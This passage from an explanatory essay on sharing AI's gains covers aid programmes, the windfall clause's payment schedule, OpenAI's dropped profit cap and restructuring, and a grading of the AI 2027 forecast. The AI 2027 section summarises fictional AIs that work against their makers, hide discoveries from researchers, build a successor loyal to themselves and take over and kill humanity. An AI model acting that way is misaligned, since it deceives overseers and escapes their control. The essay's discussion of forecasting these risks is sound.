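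| Export-Import Bank of the United States, January 2020 to September 2023 | Nearly $8 million | Finance for poorer countries to buy American AI |
| Microsoft and the technology company G42, in Kenya | $1 billion | A digital investment package that includes an innovation laboratory |

The American pledge of $100 million comes to little more than one cent for each person on Earth. The Export-Import Bank finances purchases, and the Kenyan package also serves its investors' commercial interests, so neither amount is simply a gift. Public computing programmes have mostly served researchers in rich countries. The United States set up a National AI Research Resource, Britain planned a similar one, and the European Union invested in supercomputers. Dennis and colleagues concluded that no existing initiative was large or inclusive enough to count as a global scheme.

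International meetings had produced more plans than money. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members agreed to hold a dialogue on AI governance, which Dennis and colleagues suggest as a place to negotiate benefit-sharing. The international AI summits had won safety commitments from leading companies, and the survey proposes adding benefit-sharing to their agenda. Poorer countries would first need a larger part in such talks. The United Nations examined seven major non-UN agreements and initiatives on AI and found that 118 countries had joined none of them, while the wealthy G7 countries had joined them all.

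Open-weight models have reached far more people than any of these programmes. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. By late 2026, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the closed ones. Companies publish models mainly for their own reasons, but a user in Nairobi gets the same file as one in New York. Dennis and colleagues also raise the possibility that markets might spread AI's benefits quickly enough to make special programmes redundant, and this is some evidence for it. Although the file is free, users still have to pay for the computers and electricity to run it at scale.

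A larger programme could combine the two proposals. Dennis and colleagues describe a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Its value would tend to rise with AI profits, so it would pay out most when AI was disrupting other people's incomes. If donors bought 1% of a company valued at $1.5 trillion on behalf of the 700 million people in extreme poverty, it would cost $15 billion, or 150 times the American pledge. The stake would be worth about $1,400 per person if the company grew to $100 trillion, but if the company failed, the recipients would have been better off with the $21 each that the shares had cost.

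## Sharing profits: the windfall clause and OpenAI's profit cap

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that a company could partly follow the common-good principle without giving up money it realistically expected to earn. It would promise to pay its shareholders as usual until its annual profits reached a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars, and to distribute everything above the ceiling to all of humanity. He called this promise a windfall clause. A state could similarly promise that if its output ever exceeded a very high share of the world's, such as 90%, it would divide the excess equally among everyone.

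If a firm could keep at most $1 trillion in profit a year, one that earned $5 trillion would owe $4 trillion, or $500 for each of the world's eight billion people. But it would have no financial reason to earn that $4 trillion, since it could keep none of it.

### How much a firm would owe

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, developed the idea into a contract between an AI firm and one or more *distributors*, organisations that would receive the money and spend it for the public good. OpenAI was among the funders of their work. A firm's obligation depends on its annual profit before tax, measured as a share of world output. They offer this schedule as an illustration, and the last column applies it to a world output of $100 trillion:

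| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit in this range | If world output is $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | The first $100 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | The next $900 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | The next $9 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Everything above $10 trillion |

These are marginal rates, like those of an income tax, so the clause always leaves the firm at least half of each extra dollar. In 2020 the state oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm with profits above the first threshold. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had passed 1%, the level at which they consider profits a windfall.

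The 1% rate is about what large American companies already give to charity. It is mostly meant to let the firm and the distributors practice running the system while the sums are fairly small. A court could also treat the early payments as evidence that the firm meant to be bound by the clause.

Because the thresholds rise with the world economy, a firm can owe different amounts on the same profit. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. The firm would owe $488 billion. If world output were only $100 trillion, it would owe 1% of $900 billion and 20% of $4 trillion, or $809 billion.

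### Why a firm might sign

A company that signs the windfall clause gets some benefits immediately. Customers may think better of it, and researchers who care about the public good may be more willing to work there. Governments may also be less inclined to seize the company or tax it heavily. Since voters would probably demand a share of any windfall anyway, the clause might cost the company little more than it would have lost in taxes.

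An odd precedent comes from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb and worried about criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits.

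The costs of signing come later, if at all. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate them by assuming that a windfall would continue forever and that investors discount future money by 10% a year:

expected cost = chance of a windfall × annual payment × 0.9^(years until it starts) ÷ 0.1

A firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 would face an expected cost of $649 million. That is about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year.

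By the same formula, the offer quickly becomes unattractive. If the firm had a 20% chance of a windfall starting in five years, the expected cost would be $576 billion, nearly 900 times as much. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues say "the clock is ticking." They also point out that a firm's willingness to sign is evidence against its being close to a windfall, at least if its managers are serving their shareholders. The firms that sign most readily may therefore never have to pay.

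Delay also weakens the legal case for signing. Directors of a company in Delaware, where many large American firms are incorporated, may give to charity only in the company's interest and within reason. Courts use the limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a rough guide to what is reasonable, and $809 billion would exceed it, at about 16% of $5 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which seemed reasonable then, although he eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them. This argument works well for an expected cost of $649 million but would be much harder to make for $576 billion. A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic or OpenAI, however, has more freedom to put its mission ahead of profit.

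### One winner or five

The amount that humanity receives depends heavily on how many firms share the profits. Here total profits are always $5 trillion and world output is $100 trillion:

| Firms | Profit of each | Owed by each | Total owed | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 trillion | $809 billion | $809 billion | $101 |
| 2 | $2.5 trillion | $309 billion | $618 billion | $77 |
| 3 | $1.67 trillion | $142 billion | $427 billion | $53 |
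| 5 | $1 trillion | $9 billion | $45 billion | $6 |
| 10 | $500 billion | $4 billion | $40 billion | $5 |
| 50 | $100 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Five firms together owe about an eighteenth of what one firm owes on the same total profits. The single firm owes 20% on $4 trillion of its profits, whereas each of the five earns exactly $1 trillion, the point where the 20% rate begins. Under Bostrom's trillion-dollar ceiling, the five would owe nothing, because none earns more than $1 trillion.

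O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for a world in which AI makes a few companies extraordinarily rich. They think AI services may tend towards monopoly or near-monopoly, but acknowledge that this might not happen, for instance if AI systems prove hard to transfer from one industry to another.

Competition may also pass some of the gains to customers. Suppose the five firms cut their prices until each earned only $100 billion, while selling the same amount as before. The distributors would get nothing, but customers would save $4.5 trillion a year, far more than the $809 billion that a monopolist would have owed. People would save in proportion to how much AI they bought, directly or through other products, so somebody too poor to buy any might still prefer the monopolist's $101. The five firms might instead divide the market among themselves and keep the whole $5 trillion, in which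 case the public would get neither low prices nor much of a windfall payment.

There are several ways to repair the schedule for a world with many firms.

If every threshold were a fifth as high, the five firms would again owe $809 billion. But the first threshold would then be $20 billion, which ordinary successful companies already exceed, so signing would no longer be nearly free.

**A threshold for the whole industry.** Signatories could add their profits together, apply the schedule to the total and divide the bill. Each of the five would then owe $162 billion. But a firm with $1 trillion in profits would owe only $9 billion if its rivals earned nothing, so its bill would depend mostly on their profits. If only three of the five signed, and the schedule counted only their profits, they would owe a total of $409 billion and the other two would owe nothing. Rivals would also have to negotiate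 the terms together, which could raise antitrust questions.

A flat tax of about 16% on AI profits would raise $809 billion whether one firm or fifty earned them. Governments can also tax firms that would never sign the windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax would have more democratic legitimacy than the clause, but they expect a national government to spend most of the money on its own citizens. They would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause, perhaps with an independent body to judge whether a tax qualifies.

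**Public funds.** O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a "Sovereign Automation Fund", which resembles the public fund in the survey by Dennis and colleagues but would also give people votes that they could not sell. A fund that owned 16% of every company would receive 16% of the dividends, however many companies there were. Someone would first have to pay for the shares, as with other plans based on shareholding. Boards often resist any outsider who tries to buy more than 10% or 15%. At some companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet, the founders' control would make it impossible to buy a meaningful share of the votes.

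All four repairs make the obligation more likely to apply, so firms are less willing to accept it. The original clause has a low expected cost for firms because it requires large payments only in the unlikely case that one or a few of them make enormous profits. Anyone who expects several developers to succeed should therefore put more effort into taxes or public funds than into voluntary clauses.

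### Could anyone make the winner pay?

A firm that owed $809 billion would have good reason to avoid paying, and O'Keefe and colleagues try to block the obvious ways of doing so.

- **Moving profits to another company.** The clause would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earned them.
- **Paying dividends first.** A company may pay dividends only out of its surplus, after allowing for its debts, and a binding clause would create a debt.
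- **Selling the AI to a firm that hasn't signed.** The sale price would count as profit. Suppose a system earns $1 trillion a year for ten years. If the firm keeps it, the firm owes $9 billion a year, or $90 billion in total. If it sells the system for $10 trillion in one year, it owes about $1.8 trillion.

Investors are a harder problem because they may prefer companies that haven't signed. The most responsible developers could then struggle to raise money and lose the race. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest one remedy, which is for signatories to issue new shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. But exempting new shares could leave the clause with little effect. A young company might have 100 shares when it signs and issue another 900 as it grows. If only the first 100 carried the obligation, it would shrink from $809 billion to $81 billion, and the company could reduce it further by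 buying back some of those shares.

The clause may also be hard to enforce in court. O'Keefe and colleagues think an American court would treat it as binding, partly because distributors would set up programmes relying on the money, and American judges have traditionally favoured charities that were promised a gift. But a right to sue is of little use if the court can't order anything that puts matters right. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a later analysis in a series on the clause in common-law countries, questions whether the law offers satisfactory remedies when a developer breaks the contract.

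Circumstances could also change so much that the parties no longer agree on what the contract requires. *Stable Agreements* gives the example of a man who rents a neon sign for a long period, and then a war brings restrictions on lighting at night. He would have signed a different agreement had he foreseen this. Advanced AI could cause much greater upheaval, and a windfall clause has to work after that upheaval.

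A firm that earned several per cent of world output would be among the most powerful organisations on Earth. To avoid sharing its profits, it could hire the best lawyers, lobby for a new law or intimidate officials. To help distributors enforce the clause, O'Keefe and colleagues would give them a stake in the firm, payment of their legal fees, and access to any AI that would help the firm in court. They admit that no contract can guarantee the rule of law. The clause shares only profits, so the firm would still decide how to use the AI.

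### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI made similar promises, and some have since come under the pressures that O'Keefe and colleagues worried about. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI committed to using any influence over AGI "for the benefit of all" and said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

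In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and would judge for itself whether a rival's values and safety were good enough.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped investors' returns. First-round investors could earn no more than 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. O'Keefe and colleagues list the cap as a variant of their own proposal. One advantage over their schedule is that the cap depends on each investor's return rather than the firm's share of world output. If five companies had such caps and each was moderately successful, returns at all five could exceed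 the caps.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI defended the cap as a safety measure as well as a way to share benefits. It argued that without the cap, shareholders might want the company to "capture value without bound", even if that meant releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 valued it at about $500 billion. At that value, an investor who bought in when the company was worth $5 billion would have had a hundredfold return on paper, which may have seemed remote in 2019, if the company had issued no new shares. By then investors wanted the cap removed. According to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*, half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on a restructuring that lifted the cap.

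### What the nonprofit gave up and what it kept

OpenAI's first plan, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and OpenAI revised the plan. The for-profit business is now a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints its board. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the foundation's initial stake as 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. All of them now hold ordinary shares with no limit on returns.

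The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. If the company issued no new shares, it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion to meet that condition.

Whether humanity gained or lost from this exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. In these documents, OpenAI does not give the total that investors could have earned under the cap, so suppose it was $1 trillion and that investors would have been paid first.

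| Total value to distribute | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's 26%, before any warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the foundation if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse if it makes an enormous fortune, though the warrant would then recover some of the difference. Under a windfall clause, by contrast, a company owes almost nothing if it does moderately well and a great deal if it makes an enormous fortune.

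Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, defended the change in *Built to benefit everyone*. He argued that the foundation would have major resources before AGI arrived, that its stake would grow with the company, and that the company needed a simpler structure to continue at the frontier. The promise of everything above the cap would have been worth nothing if OpenAI had run out of money before reaching it. The foundation announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI's risks.

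The blogger thezvi replied in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to future profits in a company worth well over $500 billion and exchanged them for about a quarter of the shares. He thought it also lost much of its valuable control, but he accepted that the original plan would have been far worse.

The attorneys general secured firmer terms on safety than on sharing the benefits. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A foundation committee can halt the release of a model. The rule for directors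 does not extend to prices, access or the division of profits, and neither state set a minimum that the foundation must give away.

The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the state at least 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or control. But the foundation's board may give up the special shares that let it appoint the company's directors. When the restructuring closed, seven of the foundation board's eight members, including the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The terms required one of the seven to leave the company's board within a year. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the safeguards as real concessions but questioned how effective they would be and how fair the deal was.

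### What changed in 2026

The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion on paper at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report. That made the foundation the largest American charity by estimated assets. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the total into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares.

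The holdings equal about $21 for each person on Earth, while the $41 million the foundation granted in 2025 equals half a cent per person. The low figure is not surprising, because the foundation started that year with about $14 million and the restructuring closed in late October. By December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The approved grants equal about 0.6% of the value of its holdings at the end of 2025.

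OpenAI is still far from a windfall. EconoTimes put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in November. Even if all of that were profit, it would be only half the amount needed to reach the first threshold in a $100 trillion world economy.

It is now unclear whether the promise to assist a rival still holds. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, lists five principles, and the promise is not among them. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported the omission as the end of the promise. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June and still included the promise, and under the 2025 agreements the company is supposed to publish the Charter and use its principles. California's list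 of changes that require notice includes the mission but does not mention the Charter.

The promise also works better in a race with a clear leader than in the race of late 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are so close that each could claim that no rival is about to get there first. If all three had made the same promise, each could wait for one of the others to step aside. OpenAI could also reject any rival as insufficiently safe, and it would have a financial motive to do so because admitting that a rival qualified would be very expensive.

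Altman's principles on sharing are broad and give no tax rate or threshold. He wants OpenAI to resist the concentration of power and to put AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". He also wrote that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can take part in the gains. In June, OpenAI (2026) based its public policy agenda on the same principles. Altman leaves the question of how much investors can keep largely to governments, whereas the profit cap had set a numerical limit.

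The fifth principle is adaptability. Altman promised to be open about when, how and why the principles change, which is better than changing them quietly. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observed that OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course. OpenAI had already changed its mission statement six times in nine years, removing the word "safely", according to Gioino (2026) in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

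Outsiders have had little success enforcing the original mission. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued because he thought it had abandoned that mission, and he lost, according to *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026). The company filed to go public in June, so it may soon have many more shareholders to satisfy. *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reported its value at the time as $852 billion.

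### Did the early promises survive?

Bostrom wanted people to state the common-good principle early so that it would have time to take hold. In his interview about the Asilomar principles, Joshua Greene credited Bostrom with the point that people should do this before anyone has a selfish interest in breaking the principle. OpenAI's experience only partly supports this strategy. The profit cap was OpenAI's most precise promise about money, and the company dropped it when $20 billion of investment depended on doing so. OpenAI kept its duty to benefit all of humanity, but that duty is vague enough to fit either structure.

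The nonprofit probably kept control of OpenAI because the founders set it up as a charity in 2015. That gave public officials legal authority over OpenAI's purpose, and ten years later they used it to block the plan to remove the nonprofit from control. An ordinary company with the same mission on its website could have dropped the mission without anyone's permission. The foundation's $167 billion is also a result of the founders' choice, since an ordinary company would have had no nonprofit to compensate.

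The nonprofit was a weaker defender of the cap, although it was entitled to the profits above it. Its board voted unanimously for the new terms, and most of those directors were also responsible for the company, which needed the investment. The attorneys general could have objected on humanity's behalf, but they accepted the exchange.

OpenAI's experience suggests a change to the windfall clause, though it is only one company and a promise might last longer at a company that needs less outside money. O'Keefe and colleagues already propose giving distributors a contract and perhaps shares. The distributors should also have directors who hold no position at the company, and any change to the clause should require the consent of someone outside both organisations. A firm is most likely to accept these terms while the clause's expected cost is still closer to $649 million than to $576 billion.

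## AI 2027: a detailed forecast checked against events

A promise to share a windfall looks more or less costly to a company depending on how soon it expects the windfall and how far ahead of its rivals it expects to be. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives dates and numbers for both. The scenario, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company to superintelligence in December 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for a podcast that September, reported that over a million people read the scenario within weeks, including US Vice President JD Vance.

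The authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They warned that their guesses for 2027 and later were much less certain, because by then AI would be speeding up its own development.

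*AI 2027* makes specific guesses rather than vague statements, even when the guesses are probably wrong. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland recalled that he and his co-authors gave the goals they chose for their fictional AI perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. A story with many such details is very unlikely to come true as a whole. Even ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all being right.

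### One company in front

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain is 3–9 months ahead of its American competitors. In mid-2026 the best Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. Lifland told AXRP that this picture of the race dated from early 2024, when the project began and OpenAI probably had the lead. The race looked closer by the time AI 2027 was published, he said, but changing the number of companies would have meant rewriting the whole story. He now thinks a close race is more likely.

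OpenBrain trains its models mainly to do AI research. *AI 2027* measures the resulting speedup with a *progress multiplier*. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Write code under careful management | 1.5 |
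| January 2027 | Nearly match the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Write code better and faster than any person | 4 |
| September 2027 | Do AI research better than any person | 50 |

By March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3. Together they can do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. Yet algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments still need chips and somebody still has to choose which experiments to run. To date each later step, AI 2027 estimates how long people would need without AI and divides by the speedup, so a step that would take people three years takes about seven months at five times the speed.

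The US government gets involved gradually. After Chinese spies steal a model in February 2027, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. By August, officials have a plan to seize the trailing companies' data centres for OpenBrain if America's lead is in danger. In October a whistleblower reveals that the newest model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 when DeepCent is only two months behind.

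### Two endings with one AI

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and people gradually hand over control of the economy and the armed forces. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a treaty that replaces both with a single system, Consensus-1. The two countries agree to use AI peacefully "for the benefit of all humanity", almost the words of the common-good principle. But Consensus-1 serves the AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

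In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Researchers then find that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries from them, so they shut it down and build safer models. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president effectively closes the five leading rival projects in the United States and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. This is a version of the single Western project that Hadshar and Davidson argued against. Basic incomes and foreign aid end poverty even in developing countries, but a tiny group controls the AI. When its members ask whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, they mostly avoid answering.

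The authors found the race ending more plausible and added the slowdown ending to show what success might look like. Lifland said they had struggled to write a realistic version in which the developers had more than a few months to make AI safe. Kokotajlo called the slowdown ending a "terrifying path" in his interview with Rodriguez. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, so the deaths in the race ending are less certain than the story suggests.

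Both endings of AI 2027 leave one AI in charge, although Consensus-1 represents two earlier AIs and might act much as they would have together. Lifland had no strong view on whether the real future would have one AI or many. He thought the important thing in a fast takeoff was who held power when somebody could take over. Kokotajlo reached a similar view by counting distinct models. He said that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds decide almost everything. He also thought early regulation might produce a "distributed takeoff" with millions of projects.

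### The claims due by December 2026

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published that August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead compared the scenario's mid-2026 section with actual events. The table combines their findings with those of AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and with later figures on computing power, revenue and company valuations.

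| Claim and date | Result by 5 December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents start to transform programming, mid-2025 | Met | Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026 |
| Leader is 3–9 months ahead of other companies, late 2025 | Missed | The lead among American companies was 0–2 months |
| Progress multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 1.9 by the end of the year | Not yet decidable | The authors think it is behind schedule, but have no direct measurement |
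| Leader can keep out top criminal hackers and disgruntled staff, mid-2026 | Missed | The authors judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet secure against current AI agents |
| China is about six months behind, mid-2026 | Met | The gap was about four months in August |
| China has about 12% of AI computing power, mid-2026 | Met | It has received about 10% of the total delivered since 2022 |
| China puts almost half its AI computing power under one group, mid-2026 | Missed | The authors had seen no sign of this by August |
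| Leader earns $55 billion a year, end of 2026 | Not yet decidable | OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in November |
| Leader is worth $2.5 trillion, end of 2026 | Not yet decidable | Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed in November |
| The world's active AI computing power costs $1 trillion to own, end of 2026 | Not yet decidable | Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule in 2025 |

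The gap with China was hard to judge in August. The forecasters noted that a four-month gap implied that China already had a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which did not seem to be the case. The Chinese model GLM-5.3, which has similar hacking abilities, followed about a month later. That puts the gap in hacking at about five months, closer to the scenario's figure.

The multiplier remains unresolved because the available figures measure coding, which is only part of research. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast at coding. Kokotajlo's own estimate was twice as fast, while a METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low. If coding takes half of researchers' time, doubling its speed makes the whole job 1.33 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes the job 1.6 times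 as fast. The forecast's claim for early 2026 falls between those two results.

The security result also depends on what the claim covers. The authors thought the companies might do better if the claim covered only the theft of model weights.

### The authors' grades and their changing dates

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, but scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, were far behind. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

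To turn the 65% into a forecast, they divided the time from publication to each remaining stage of the scenario by 0.65. The start of 2027 is 21 months after publication, and 21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32 months, which leads to December 2027. The end of 2027 is 33 months after publication, which becomes about 51 months, or mid-2029. At that speed, progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power to slow, so their adjusted estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

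The 65% figure depends on the method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep it from dominating the result. A plain average of the predictions gives 75%. The length of coding task that AI can complete was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error.

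In August they raised the overall estimate to 70–90%. They had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up. Their largest error was in predicting how many people would name AI as an important problem.

They have also changed their forecasts several times. In the table below, AGI means AI that at least matches top experts at almost all cognitive tasks. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it to write software. A superhuman coder is a somewhat stronger system. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened.

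| Date | Forecast | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI is 2028, and Lifland's for a superhuman coder is 2030 | Starting point |
| July 2025 | The model's median for a superhuman coder moves about 1.5 years later | Changes to the model |
| September 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI is 2029 | A better model, steady growth in the length of coding tasks, and a METR study in which AI slowed programmers down |
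| December 2025 | Medians for an automated coder are late 2029 (Kokotajlo) and early 2032 (Lifland) | A new model of timelines and takeoff |
| April 2026 | The same medians move to mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Faster growth in the length of coding tasks, and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Forecasts move slightly earlier | New methods based on coding speedups and company revenue |

The April changes come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo had thought that an automated coder would have to complete tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced this to one year. Lifland credited two outside critics, Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, with finding faults in the original timelines model.

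Newspapers overstated one of the revisions. *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, not the median. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other single year, and still have a median of 2030. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, reports that the Guardian and other papers compared the old most likely year with the new medians. That comparison suggested a delay of three years, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two, from 2028 to about 2030.

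The August method's forecast still depends heavily on uncertain measurements. The method subtracts one from AI's speedup of coding and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo assumed a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 for an automated coder. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. Starting from the Anthropic survey's speedup of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months gives mid-2027. Starting from METR's lowest figure, 1.04, with the five-month doubling time gives spring 2030.

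### What a good score is evidence for

The grades are fairly good evidence that trends in AI can continue for a year or two, and that AI 2027 extended them well. AI 2027 also made measurable claims, so anyone can find its mistakes. But most of these claims concern computing power, revenue and coding, so we learn little from them about how many organisations will control the resulting AI.

*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a "Plateau" scenario that shares some of *AI 2027*'s predictions but ends very differently. In this scenario, software teams routinely use coding agents by mid-2026, but then progress stalls and development spreads to many smaller systems. It predicted the use of coding agents about as well as *AI 2027* did, so that success can't show which of the two endings is more likely.

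Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to a world with one or two dominant systems. If the trends of 2025 and 2026 were equally likely in that world and in a world with many powers, the estimate should stay at 30% even if the scenario predicted every trend correctly. A result that is twice as likely in the world with many powers should lower it to about 18%. The narrow lead among American companies and China's failure to merge its AI projects may be results of this kind. They are two of the three misses in the table, and both concern the scenario's assumption that AI development becomes concentrated.

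They don't rule it out. In the slowdown ending it takes a presidential decision to merge the American projects, and a president could merge companies that were level with one another. Lifland also told AXRP that a government's favourite company could probably crush its competitors even if their models were nearly as good. On the other hand, he expected a closer race to leave more centres of power to check one another, though it could also make the companies less careful. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario with more competing AIs, Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*

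### Ten endings and no favourite

The Centre for Future Generations wrote five scenarios, each with two endings, and does not single out one path as the forecast. The scenarios differ mainly in whether progress is gradual or AI that does research makes it rapid, and in whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop advanced AI.

In one ending of "Plateau", AI becomes a cheap and ordinary tool. In the other, a research group removes the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks. Governments then ban the publication of the largest models. In "Big AI", a few firms dominate the market. AI workers drive economic growth in one ending, and in the other the firms become too powerful even for governments to challenge.

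Readers can also check these scenarios against events. "Plateau" has investment drying up and progress levelling off by late 2026, but Anthropic raised $81 billion and OpenAI's base models were improving faster than before. If one of the Centre's scenarios is wrong, it still has four others, whereas an error in *AI 2027* affects everything that follows in the forecast.

The Centre's method helps test whether a policy works in more than one future. For example, the windfall clause would raise far less from five firms than from one with the same total profits, while a flat tax would raise the same amount either way. A finance minister can therefore see that the tax is the safer choice without knowing how likely either future is.

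*AI 2027* is more useful for working out when officials would have to act. In the story, spies steal a model eight months before the Oversight Committee exists, so a government that waited for an obvious crisis before improving security would be too late. The exact months may be wrong, but officials can prepare for the order of events and check it as time passes. A single scenario can't show whether the same preparations would help if five companies were equally advanced, or if AI improved slowly.

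A government can't work out from the Centre's scenarios or the story in *AI 2027* how much to spend on a measure that helps in only some futures. Suppose a $1 billion programme would prevent $20 billion of damage in one of the Centre's ten endings and do nothing in the others. The programme is worth the money only if that ending has more than a 5% chance. If the ten endings were equally likely, each would have a 10% chance and the programme would be justified, but the Centre doesn't claim that they are. The government would have to get a probability from forecasters and decide how far to trust it.

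## How well long-range forecasts have done

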